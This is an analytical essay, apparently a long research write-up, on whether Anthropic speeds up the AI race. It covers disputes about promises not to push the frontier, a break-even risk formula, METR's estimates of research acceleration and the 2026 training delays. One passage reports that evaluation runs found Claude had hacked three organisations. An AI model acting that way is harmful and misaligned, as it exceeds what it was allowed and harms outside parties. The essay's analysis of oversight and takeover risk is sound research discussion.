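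Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises a story that the news site Axios published on 25 November. Axios's sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that people will and should hand over authority to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this, saying that Amodei has consistently argued for human control and that it trains Claude to preserve human oversight.

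Anonymous sources are weak evidence for a charge like this, especially when competitors benefit from it. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had both spoken publicly against giving up control, and Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in the story mostly means OpenAI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that not everyone there thinks it is good. Many of the people critics call handoverists may be predicting an outcome they would rather avoid.

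Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He called turning government over to AI a terrible idea. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, whether the ruler is a person or a machine. He distinguished governing from particular tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he often favours automation. He would accept limits even there, because using AI too autonomously to build its successors might make it improve faster than people can control. He repeated Anthropic's statement that it doesn't expect full autonomy in that work to be safe. He added that other companies' products automate just as much, whatever slogans their chief executives repeat.

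The public record mostly supports Amodei. Mowshowitz found his answer consistent with his other public statements. The closest thing to the charge that Mowshowitz could find was a slide from a 2023 presentation on the RSP, and he doubts the company had fully approved it. The Straits Times points out that Amodei did not address two of his earlier remarks. In February 2026, he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI, which fits his distinction between tasks and government reasonably well. In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. That sounds like a forecast, but it is harder to reconcile with a future in which people remain in charge.

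The newsletter essay *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects to his defence on the grounds that no democratic process decided to build the technology. Anthropic did ask about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude, but the company alone chose whether and how to use their answers. The essay also quotes Amodei telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might one day have input into those principles, but not yet, because legislation is so slow. When CBS asked whether he would give the technology to the government, he spoke of oversight by a combination of democracies and said this would take years. If superintelligence arrives sooner, the companies will have made the most important decisions before any such oversight exists.

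Mowshowitz makes the more difficult objection, against every frontier company. He thinks that once superintelligence exists there will be very strong pressure to let it decide things, and that every alternative he knows of is either worse or unstable. A government that keeps people in charge of each decision, for example, could lose out to one that doesn't. He argues that the companies have no plan for avoiding this and only hope that somebody will work it out later. Mowshowitz concludes in *AI #197* that without a good plan for even an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. This objection doesn't depend on what Amodei wants, which his post explains convincingly.

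### A break-even calculation

How much acceleration would it take to cancel the good that a careful company does? A simple formula helps to show where people disagree:

Change in risk = r·D − p·(q·s + (1−q)·e)

Here p is the risk of catastrophe without Anthropic, and q is the chance that Anthropic builds the system whose behaviour settles the outcome. If it does, its greater care lowers the risk by a fraction s. If another company does, Anthropic's research and example still lower the risk by a fraction e. D is how many months sooner the system arrives because of Anthropic, and r is the risk that each of those months adds. A positive result means that Anthropic makes the world more dangerous.

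To illustrate the method with invented numbers, let p be 20%, q 0.3, s 0.25, e 0.03 and r 0.2 percentage points a month. The benefit is then p × (q·s + (1−q)·e) = 20% × (0.075 + 0.021) = 1.92 percentage points. Dividing this by r gives a break-even point of 9.6 months, so with these numbers Anthropic lowers the risk overall if it speeds AI up by less than that.

A more sceptical reader might set s at 0.05 and e at zero. The benefit then falls to 0.3 points and the break-even point to 1.5 months. Suppose both readers agree that Anthropic has brought superintelligence forward by six months, which adds 1.2 points of risk. The hopeful reader concludes that the company has lowered total risk by 0.72 points, while the sceptic concludes that the company has raised it by 0.9 points.

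| Inputs | Benefit, in percentage points | Break-even, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful set | 1.92 | 9.6 |
| Hopeful, but s = 0.05 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| Hopeful, but e = 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Hopeful, but q = 0.15 | 1.26 | 6.3 |
| Hopeful, but r = 0.4 | 1.92 | 4.8 |
| Hopeful, but p = 90% | 8.64 | 43.2 |
| Sceptical set (s = 0.05, e = 0) | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The last two rows may be surprising. Raising the baseline risk to 90% makes Anthropic look better, because the same proportional reduction in risk then prevents more harm. People who share MIRI's pessimism reach the opposite verdict because they put s and e close to zero. With p at 90%, s at 0.01 and e at zero, the company breaks even at about six weeks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says his verdict on the company depends on whether its methods can solve the problem, which in this formula is mostly a question about s and e.

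A small change in e also matters more than an equal change in s, because in this example another company builds the decisive system 70% of the time. Raising e by 0.01 offsets 0.7 months of acceleration, while raising s by 0.01 offsets 0.3 months. If Anthropic probably won't build that system, its effect on its rivals deserves more attention than its internal standards do.

The monthly risk r is the hardest input to estimate, and it is unlikely to stay constant. An early speed-up takes away time governments and researchers could have used to prepare, but researchers could learn less about alignment from the models of that period. A speed-up near the end leaves researchers less time to study the most dangerous systems. In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano put a "material risk of AI takeover" within six to twelve months, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now has an intelligence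 explosion in 2027 as his baseline scenario. If they are right, losing a month now probably does much more harm than losing a month in 2021.

The formula has no term for the legitimising effect, but a reader who thinks Anthropic's reputation has weakened regulation could make e negative. If e is −0.03 and the other hopeful inputs are unchanged, break-even falls to 5.4 months. If s is also 0.05, there is no break-even point, because the company does net harm even if it hasn't sped anything up.

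The break-even test also leaves out the medical and economic benefits of earlier AI, and a future in which people survive but lose control of their government. It compares Anthropic only with a world without Anthropic. Samin thinks the company's main contribution could have been to help make sure nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe, and Anthropic could pass the test and still have done far less good than that.

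The inputs also depend on one another. To raise q, Anthropic has to build stronger models sooner, which raises D. Anthropic would need a lead for its care to make much difference to s, and a rival that keeps pace shortens that lead.

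## Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Several people say Anthropic's leaders told them the company planned to limit how much it sped up the AI race by building strong models for research and letting competitors release theirs first. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as the leading model. Members of the safety community still disagree about whether that broke a promise.

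Mikhail Samin gathered much of the evidence in a long post against Anthropic in November 2025. He mixes published documents, which anyone can check, with personal memories of conversations and secondhand claims from unnamed sources. These three kinds of evidence don't deserve equal weight.

### What Anthropic said in public

Anthropic came closest to a written assurance in its 2023 statement of its views, where it said it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also warned that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working far behind the frontier. Anthropic had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

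This describes a goal and one act of restraint, but sets no rule for later models. Raymond Arnold, a regular LessWrong writer, noted that the wording seemed to imply Claude was still slightly ahead of rivals' public models. He wondered whether Anthropic was comparing Claude with rivals' unreleased models.

Dario Amodei went a little further on a Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2023. He said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead", building far bigger models than other companies or stirring up hype about them, but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". A listener could easily conclude that Anthropic meant to stay slightly behind, though Amodei did not say it would never release the best model.

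Anthropic gave investors a different message in a leaked pitch deck, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 then made scaling depend on its safeguards, but did not commit Anthropic to staying behind other companies.

### What people say they heard

The best-known witness is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. He wrote that Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment not to "meaningfully advance" the frontier. The statement later disappeared from the internet, but Arnold says he read it before then.

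Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a more detailed account in the discussion under *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a 2024 forum post. He recalled talking to Amodei in late October 2022 and learning that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best models and wait for someone else to go first. Gwern thought the first two Claude releases fitted this policy. His conversation was separate from Moskovitz's, but he described it only after Moskovitz's account was public and said he had the same impression as everyone else, so that account may have influenced his memory.

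Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, by contrast, said that when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. He understood that it would think carefully about releases and advance capabilities for the sake of safety.

The remaining accounts are weaker. One commenter heard people at or close to Anthropic say that it wouldn't advance the state of the art, but never asked for details. Another remembered an employee saying that the company meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind, which the employee later denied. In early 2023 Arnold reported that an employee had told him, roughly, that Anthropic wanted to be near the front but not at it. Samin first printed Arnold's paraphrase as the employee's own words, but removed it and apologised after a reader pointed out the mistake.

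Samin also says that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, got the same impression as Moskovitz. Samin adds that Anthropic's leaders made the promise to prospective employees. His sources are anonymous, so these claims are hearsay to everyone else.

### The release of Claude 3 Opus

In its announcement, Anthropic described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and said that it beat its peers on most common benchmarks. The company also said that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Readers who had expected Anthropic to stay behind the frontier saw this as a change of policy.

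Opus had a small measured lead over GPT-4, scoring 86.8% to GPT-4's 86.4% on a test of about 16,000 questions across many subjects, according to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* Anthropic had also compared Opus mostly with the original public version of GPT-4, which was a year old. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. In the figures compiled in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark where both had scores. Opus may well have led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, but nobody had published a GPT-4 Turbo result for comparison.

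People who tried the models also found them close. One commenter tested them on 267 word puzzles from the New York Times game Connections, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Others found Opus slightly better in their own work. Slashdot's *Claude 3 Surpasses GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena for the First Time* reports that Opus took first place later that month on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Versions of GPT-4 had led it since about May 2023.

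A critic in the forum discussion argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Opus outperformed its rivals. If it didn't, the announcement was misleading. If it did, Anthropic had misled those who believed the company would stay behind.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, thought the advertising was enough to count against Anthropic. He argued that nobody can hold the company to a commitment if its own claim to have crossed a line doesn't count as evidence. Another commenter replied that marketing staff often make exaggerated claims that leaders and technical staff don't believe. That is a good reason to doubt that Opus was far ahead. But Habryka's argument is stronger on whether Anthropic still felt bound, because a company trying to stay in second place would have had little reason to keep advertising its model as the smartest on the market.

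*Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative*, another forum post, weighs the pressure that a smaller lead puts on OpenAI against the race to the top. Someone could think the release did good and still think Anthropic broke its word.

Whether it did depends heavily on which version of the assurance one accepts:

| Assurance | Evidence | Did Claude 3 Opus break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't race ahead or stir up hype | Public statement: Amodei on a podcast | Arguably, through its advertising |
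| Scale only as safeguards allow | Public text: the RSP | Not merely by taking the lead |
| Don't meaningfully advance the frontier | First-hand recollection: Moskovitz, whose original statement is gone | Doubtful on the launch benchmarks |
| Release only second-best models | First-hand recollection: Gwern | Yes on Chatbot Arena, no on most benchmarks against GPT-4 Turbo |
| Stay 18 or 24 months behind | First-hand recollection: a commenter, disputed by the employee | Yes |
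| Think carefully about releases | First-hand recollection: Hubinger | Not clearly |

People often drop the word "meaningfully" when they retell the story. A promise with that word in it would have allowed Anthropic a small lead, but it would be much harder to reconcile with the company's later releases, several of which Anthropic itself described as advancing the frontier.

### A promise, an intention or an impression

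The main evidence that Anthropic broke a promise comes from Moskovitz, who understood Amodei to be describing a commitment. As an investor, Moskovitz had good reason to listen closely to what the chief executive said about strategy. But nobody has published a record of the conversation, and even Samin says it is unclear whether Gwern took Amodei's words as a commitment or as a description of current policy.

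Some people doubt that there was ever a promise. One commenter found it hard to believe that investors would give billions of dollars to a company that had promised never to release a product substantially better than its main competitor's. Gwern replied by pointing to a company, evidently OpenAI, that had raised enormous sums while telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". He also thought the pitch deck was compatible with what Amodei had told him, because Anthropic could keep its best model unreleased and still discourage new competitors, who would know that it could release something better as soon as they became a threat. That is logically possible, but few investors would have understood the pitch that way.

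A third explanation is that Anthropic intended to hold back, then changed its mind without telling people. Some employees told Arnold at a social event that there had never been an explicit commitment, though not pushing the frontier might have been something they were "generally trying to do" a couple of years earlier. One commenter guessed that the change came in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because of ChatGPT. Hubinger said that by 2024 the strategy was to write safety commitments into the RSP and scale within them. Critics answered that the RSP didn't include any announcement that it replaced an earlier policy. Someone who believed Anthropic had such a policy could read the RSP as a promise to scale safely while staying at or behind the frontier.

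This third explanation fits the evidence best. It accounts for Gwern's memory, the employees' description and the restraint over the first Claude, without requiring anyone to have lied. Hubinger's account fits less well, although people inside and outside the company may have heard different things. Still, this explanation doesn't clear Anthropic of blame, because some people probably invested in the company or joined it thinking it wouldn't race, and Anthropic benefited from that belief without correcting it.

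Arnold considered a wider range of possibilities, from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to deliberate deception. He thought even careless communication was serious when someone was raising huge sums to build dangerous technology. Another commenter, who once worked on a private project at MIRI, thinks that Anthropic probably did good by pushing the frontier, but that its leaders were either dishonest about whether they would do so or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour.

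Amodei or his staff probably gave several people the impression that Anthropic would hold back. The recollections aren't enough to establish the exact words, any conditions, or whether Amodei meant to bind the company. Anthropic could have settled most of this in 2022 with a short public statement of whether the limit applied to training or only to release, how it would measure a lead, and whether it would announce a change. It could also have added a sentence to the RSP saying that the earlier approach had ended.

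In early 2023, well before Claude 3, a forum writer called sergia urged others to demand public answers from Anthropic. A commenter suggested that the company start by publishing its board list, bylaws and table of shareholders. Those documents would have shown who controlled Anthropic, but not what its leaders had told investors privately.

### Samin's other evidence and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on alignment at Anthropic, rejected much of Samin's post. He said that several citations came from people he knew to have lied about the company, and that private information supported very different conclusions. He accepted some of the underlying facts but strongly disagreed with how Samin presented them. He didn't identify the people or share the information, and one reader complained that comments like his mostly amount to asking others to defer to his judgement. Readers have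 to place the same kind of trust in Samin's anonymous sources.

Richard Ngo, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, agreed that the post contained evidence of "various shady things". But he thought "untrustworthy" was too vague without a comparison to other AI companies or to companies in general. He also thought Samin had not separated deception from a change of mind. He suggested using the post as a collection of links, which is sensible for claims that rest on documents but doesn't help much with the private assurances.

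One of Samin's complaints does start from a public text, Anthropic's 2023 statement that it should act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise. He contrasts this with Amodei's statement in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the idea that there would be no way to control the technology. The two statements are compatible, because someone can doubt that control is impossible and still prepare for the possibility. Samin's stronger point is that he could find no published account of what evidence would make Anthropic call for a halt.

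His account of the concealed non-disparagement clauses is better supported, because the dispute was about a written contract and someone who had signed one contradicted the company's description of it. After Habryka revealed the clauses in July 2024, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company was removing them and that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, adding that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic had by then released from his agreement, said that it had explicitly forbidden him to discuss it and that he saw no way to misread it.

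### Candour about effective altruism

Critics make a related complaint about how Anthropic describes its connection to effective altruism. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", and that she didn't identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization".

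A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum answered with a list of public ties to the movement. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the pledge of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei had once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, and three of the movement's largest funders were early investors in Anthropic. Another forum member found that Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding website described the couple as excited about effective altruism. Some readers thought it unfair to cite a wedding website, and she could have changed her mind by 2025, but the website does make her claim to know little about the movement look evasive.

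An Anthropic employee replied that the quotations gave a misleading picture and weren't something the employee would have said. The employee identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did too, and thought the company was far more effective altruist in character than almost any other large firm. But the employee thought it was very hard to come across well when a journalist was looking for damaging quotations.

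Anthropic also had an understandable reason to distance itself from effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had been one of its most prominent donors, and Nanda pointed out that many people in technology had a low opinion of the movement. The forum writer said Anthropic could have acknowledged that the movement's ideas motivated many of its staff, and that being evasive about something so easy to check made the company harder to trust when more was at stake.

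## What releases, spending and delays show about racing

Anthropic has competed openly for first place since 2022, whatever Dario Amodei told investors that year. In early 2024 Claude 3 Opus set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and Anthropic models have set it again since, including in 2026. In 2026 the company also kept its strongest models from the public for months and postponed a training run. Weighing the launches that critics cite against the delays that supporters cite requires knowing how large each was and whether it changed what rivals did.

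### Launches, computing power and automated research

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile essay by a developer who uses Claude, lists these dates and argues that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly coincide with launches and fundraising. The writer admits having no proof that anyone planned the timing. The timing is weak evidence, because a company that launches products or raises money every few weeks will publish almost any essay close to one or the other.

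The launches themselves matter more. Releasing Opus 5.5 gave OpenAI and Google a stronger product to match just when Amodei was asking companies to improve their models more slowly. The release didn't contradict his request outright, because Anthropic had presumably finished training the model by the time he asked.

In his criticism, Nathan Calvin pointed to $500 billion of deals for computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied publicly that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. He is right about the timing, but contracts of that size last for years, and Anthropic will probably need to keep selling very capable models to pay for them.

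Anthropic also reports that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" while people supervise rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the share doesn't measure how fast the research is moving. It would rise even if Claude only took over tasks that people would have finished just as quickly.

In its listing prospectus, Anthropic presents models that help to build their successors as an advantage. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. The two positions are compatible if partial automation is safe and Anthropic's measurements are accurate enough to show when it is approaching full automation.

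### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

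Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In its main benchmark analysis, the team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

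That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

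Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. These later models don't fit the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

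METR was confident that the speed-up wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. So Anthropic's huge contracts are evidence of what it intends to do, but they don't explain the speed-up so far. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another described trying many more ideas because an experiment no longer took a day or two to program.

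Anthropic had been more reassuring in its public risk report of August 2026, where it said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

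Anthropic's claim and METR's can both be true, because Anthropic was estimating only the speed-up from AI, while METR's headline figure includes every cause. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a simple additive calculation shows that AI alone has multiplied Anthropic's speed by 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8, which is less than double. But the gap between 1.8 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so "not yet" conveyed more confidence than the evidence allowed.

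Anthropic's earlier report had similar faults. METR (2026) reviewed the February version in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The October figures include even weaker evidence from informal Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true across the company, its models would be improving far faster than they are.

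| Measure | Figure | Producer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic | Measures who does the work, not how fast it goes |
| Research speed-up from AI | Below 2x in August 2026 | Anthropic | Private version was less certain |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12x in October 2026 | Anthropic staff | Informal self-reports |
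| Progress on benchmarks, Anthropic's models | 1.9x since October 2025 | METR | Covers well-specified tasks |
| Progress on benchmarks, all developers' models | 1.4x | METR | Does not show why the figure is lower |

A high self-reported figure helps Anthropic persuade investors that it will stay ahead, while a low one helps it persuade everyone else that the danger is not yet close. Readers can't tell from the published number which incentive influenced it, if either did. Even a rough outside estimate is therefore worth more, and METR's is more credible because METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

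METR still depended on Anthropic for the data. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

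In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Faster progress on benchmarks may not mean equally fast progress on ordinary work. The Tech Trenches writer switched from Opus 4.6 back to Opus 4.5 within weeks because the newer model stopped following instructions, and avoided the latest model for most of the year. This is one customer's experience and concerns products rather than research, but it fits METR's caution that its evidence mostly involves tasks with clear answers.

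### Models held back

Anthropic's longest known delay of 2026 was in releasing Mythos, its most powerful class of model. Amodei says the company had the first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, after strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave selected partners access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He estimates that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead, and he has since cited this in response to his critics.

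If Amodei's dates are right, the delay cost Anthropic revenue, since it could have sold the model to everyone four months earlier. The delay also didn't keep out every unauthorised user. Tech Trenches notes that one such group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

A release delay only partly restrains racing, though. It gives people outside the company time to prepare, which was its purpose, but the company can still use the model in its own research. By October, Anthropic's staff were relying on internal models that the public had never seen. A company could hold back every new model for four months and still improve the next one as fast as before.

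Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, during the summer. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that staff reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs had discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations. Almost any company would want to change something after that. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had safety concerns, so stopping work in response to trouble doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its main rival.

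### The delayed training run

The measures of 30 November went further, because they affected how fast Anthropic develops models as well as when it sells them. Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from being copied by a thief. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

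Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects. They came from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running the model). One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that sacrifices like this made the announcement more than a delay. If the transfer lasts, it may well matter more than the six-week delay, because those employees would otherwise be making models stronger.

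Under a separate rule, Anthropic must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for work aimed at making later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished three internal models between July and October, so two weeks is a noticeable part of the time between models, but it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

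A six-week delay would offset only part of the speedup at a company whose progress has roughly doubled. Even if all improvement stopped for those six weeks, Anthropic would still have 46 productive weeks in a year instead of 52. At METR's central rate of 1.9 times the old pace, the average over the year would fall to 1.9 × 46/52, or about 1.7 times. The delay would bring the company back to its earlier speed only near the bottom of METR's range, at 1.1. The true effect is probably smaller, because engineers can keep improving existing models while a pretraining run waits.

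The six-week delay looks larger when compared with Anthropic's lead in the race. If the company is two months ahead, six weeks is most of that lead. Amodei and his critics can therefore agree on the dates but disagree about whether the delay is substantial.

Outsiders have to take those dates on trust because, as Tech Trenches observes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November plan or will see pretraining begin. The writer still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. According to the essay, Anthropic said in the prospectus that the delay was to protect the weights from theft, and warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

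This earlier disclosure shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay to win favourable headlines after the listing. But protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit might have made part of the same decision. The staff transfer and the 14-day rule are harder to explain as commercial decisions.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. Even without those purchases, a rise wouldn't show that the measures cost Anthropic nothing, since investors might have welcomed other things in the essay or expected regulation to favour the company.

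In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. The November measures don't have that condition, which makes them better evidence that the company will accept some disadvantage alone. They still fall far short of what some forecasters think the danger requires. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt at an agreement with China. Someone who shares that view will regard six weeks as a gesture, however much it sets Anthropic back.

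### Whether rivals went faster

Anthropic's conduct is good evidence that the company itself is racing. Critics who say it accelerates the race would also have to show that OpenAI, Google and others built dangerous models sooner because of Anthropic.

Counting records or measuring leads can't show how much rivals sped up. Suppose Anthropic sets a record in May and OpenAI matches it in July. If OpenAI had planned to finish in July anyway, Anthropic's release didn't change its schedule. If OpenAI had planned to finish in October and cut its testing short, the release brought its model forward by three months. Anthropic's lead is two months in both cases.

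METR's figure for the whole field doesn't show whether Anthropic speeds up other companies either. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither explanation involves one company influencing another. OpenAI is also building AI systems to do its research, so the whole field could accelerate for the same technical reason without anyone reacting to Claude.

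Researchers could compare a rival's plans before a Claude release with what it did afterwards, including its training dates, the weeks it allowed for testing, and the computing power it assigned to the project. Launch dates alone would be misleading, because a company can announce a model a week early to spoil a competitor's publicity without having developed it any faster. A shortened testing period would be much stronger evidence of racing. It would also help to compare reactions to Anthropic's releases with reactions to OpenAI's and Google's, since a general increase in chips or talent could otherwise look like a response to Anthropic.

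Rivals' own statements, especially internal messages written at the time, could show why they acted as they did. Remmelt Ellen's account of how Google and Meta changed course after ChatGPT offers some evidence of this kind. Nobody seems to have published a similar before-and-after comparison for a Claude release.

Both sides make claims about cause that go beyond their evidence. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic draws others into a capabilities race, which is plausible given how companies compete. Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record validates its strategy, but the strategy depends on how other companies behave, and Anthropic's record can't show what they would have done without the company.

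The Mythos delay may help show whether rivals hurry mainly because they learn that a stronger model is possible or mainly because they are losing customers. Between February and April, rivals may not have known how strong the model was. From April to June they knew about it, but most customers couldn't buy it. Their plans should have changed in April if the first explanation is right, while the larger change should have come after June if the second is right. This matters for Anthropic's policy because, under the first explanation, announcing a model and then holding it back would still speed up the race.

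Distrust of its rivals may also push Anthropic to race. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier wrote on 1 December that the company keeps advancing the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He worried that this gave Anthropic an institutional incentive to think badly of its competitors' intentions. He could observe the company's attitude, but he couldn't measure its effect on OpenAI's schedule.

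Outside evaluators now work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If their agreements allow it, they could ask whether a competitor's launch has ever led either company to start a training run early or finish its safety tests sooner.

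## What changed in each version of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic decided on its 2026 delays case by case. By contrast, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) it had promised in advance to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but it had already qualified that promise in a footnote in October 2024.

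### How the policy worked

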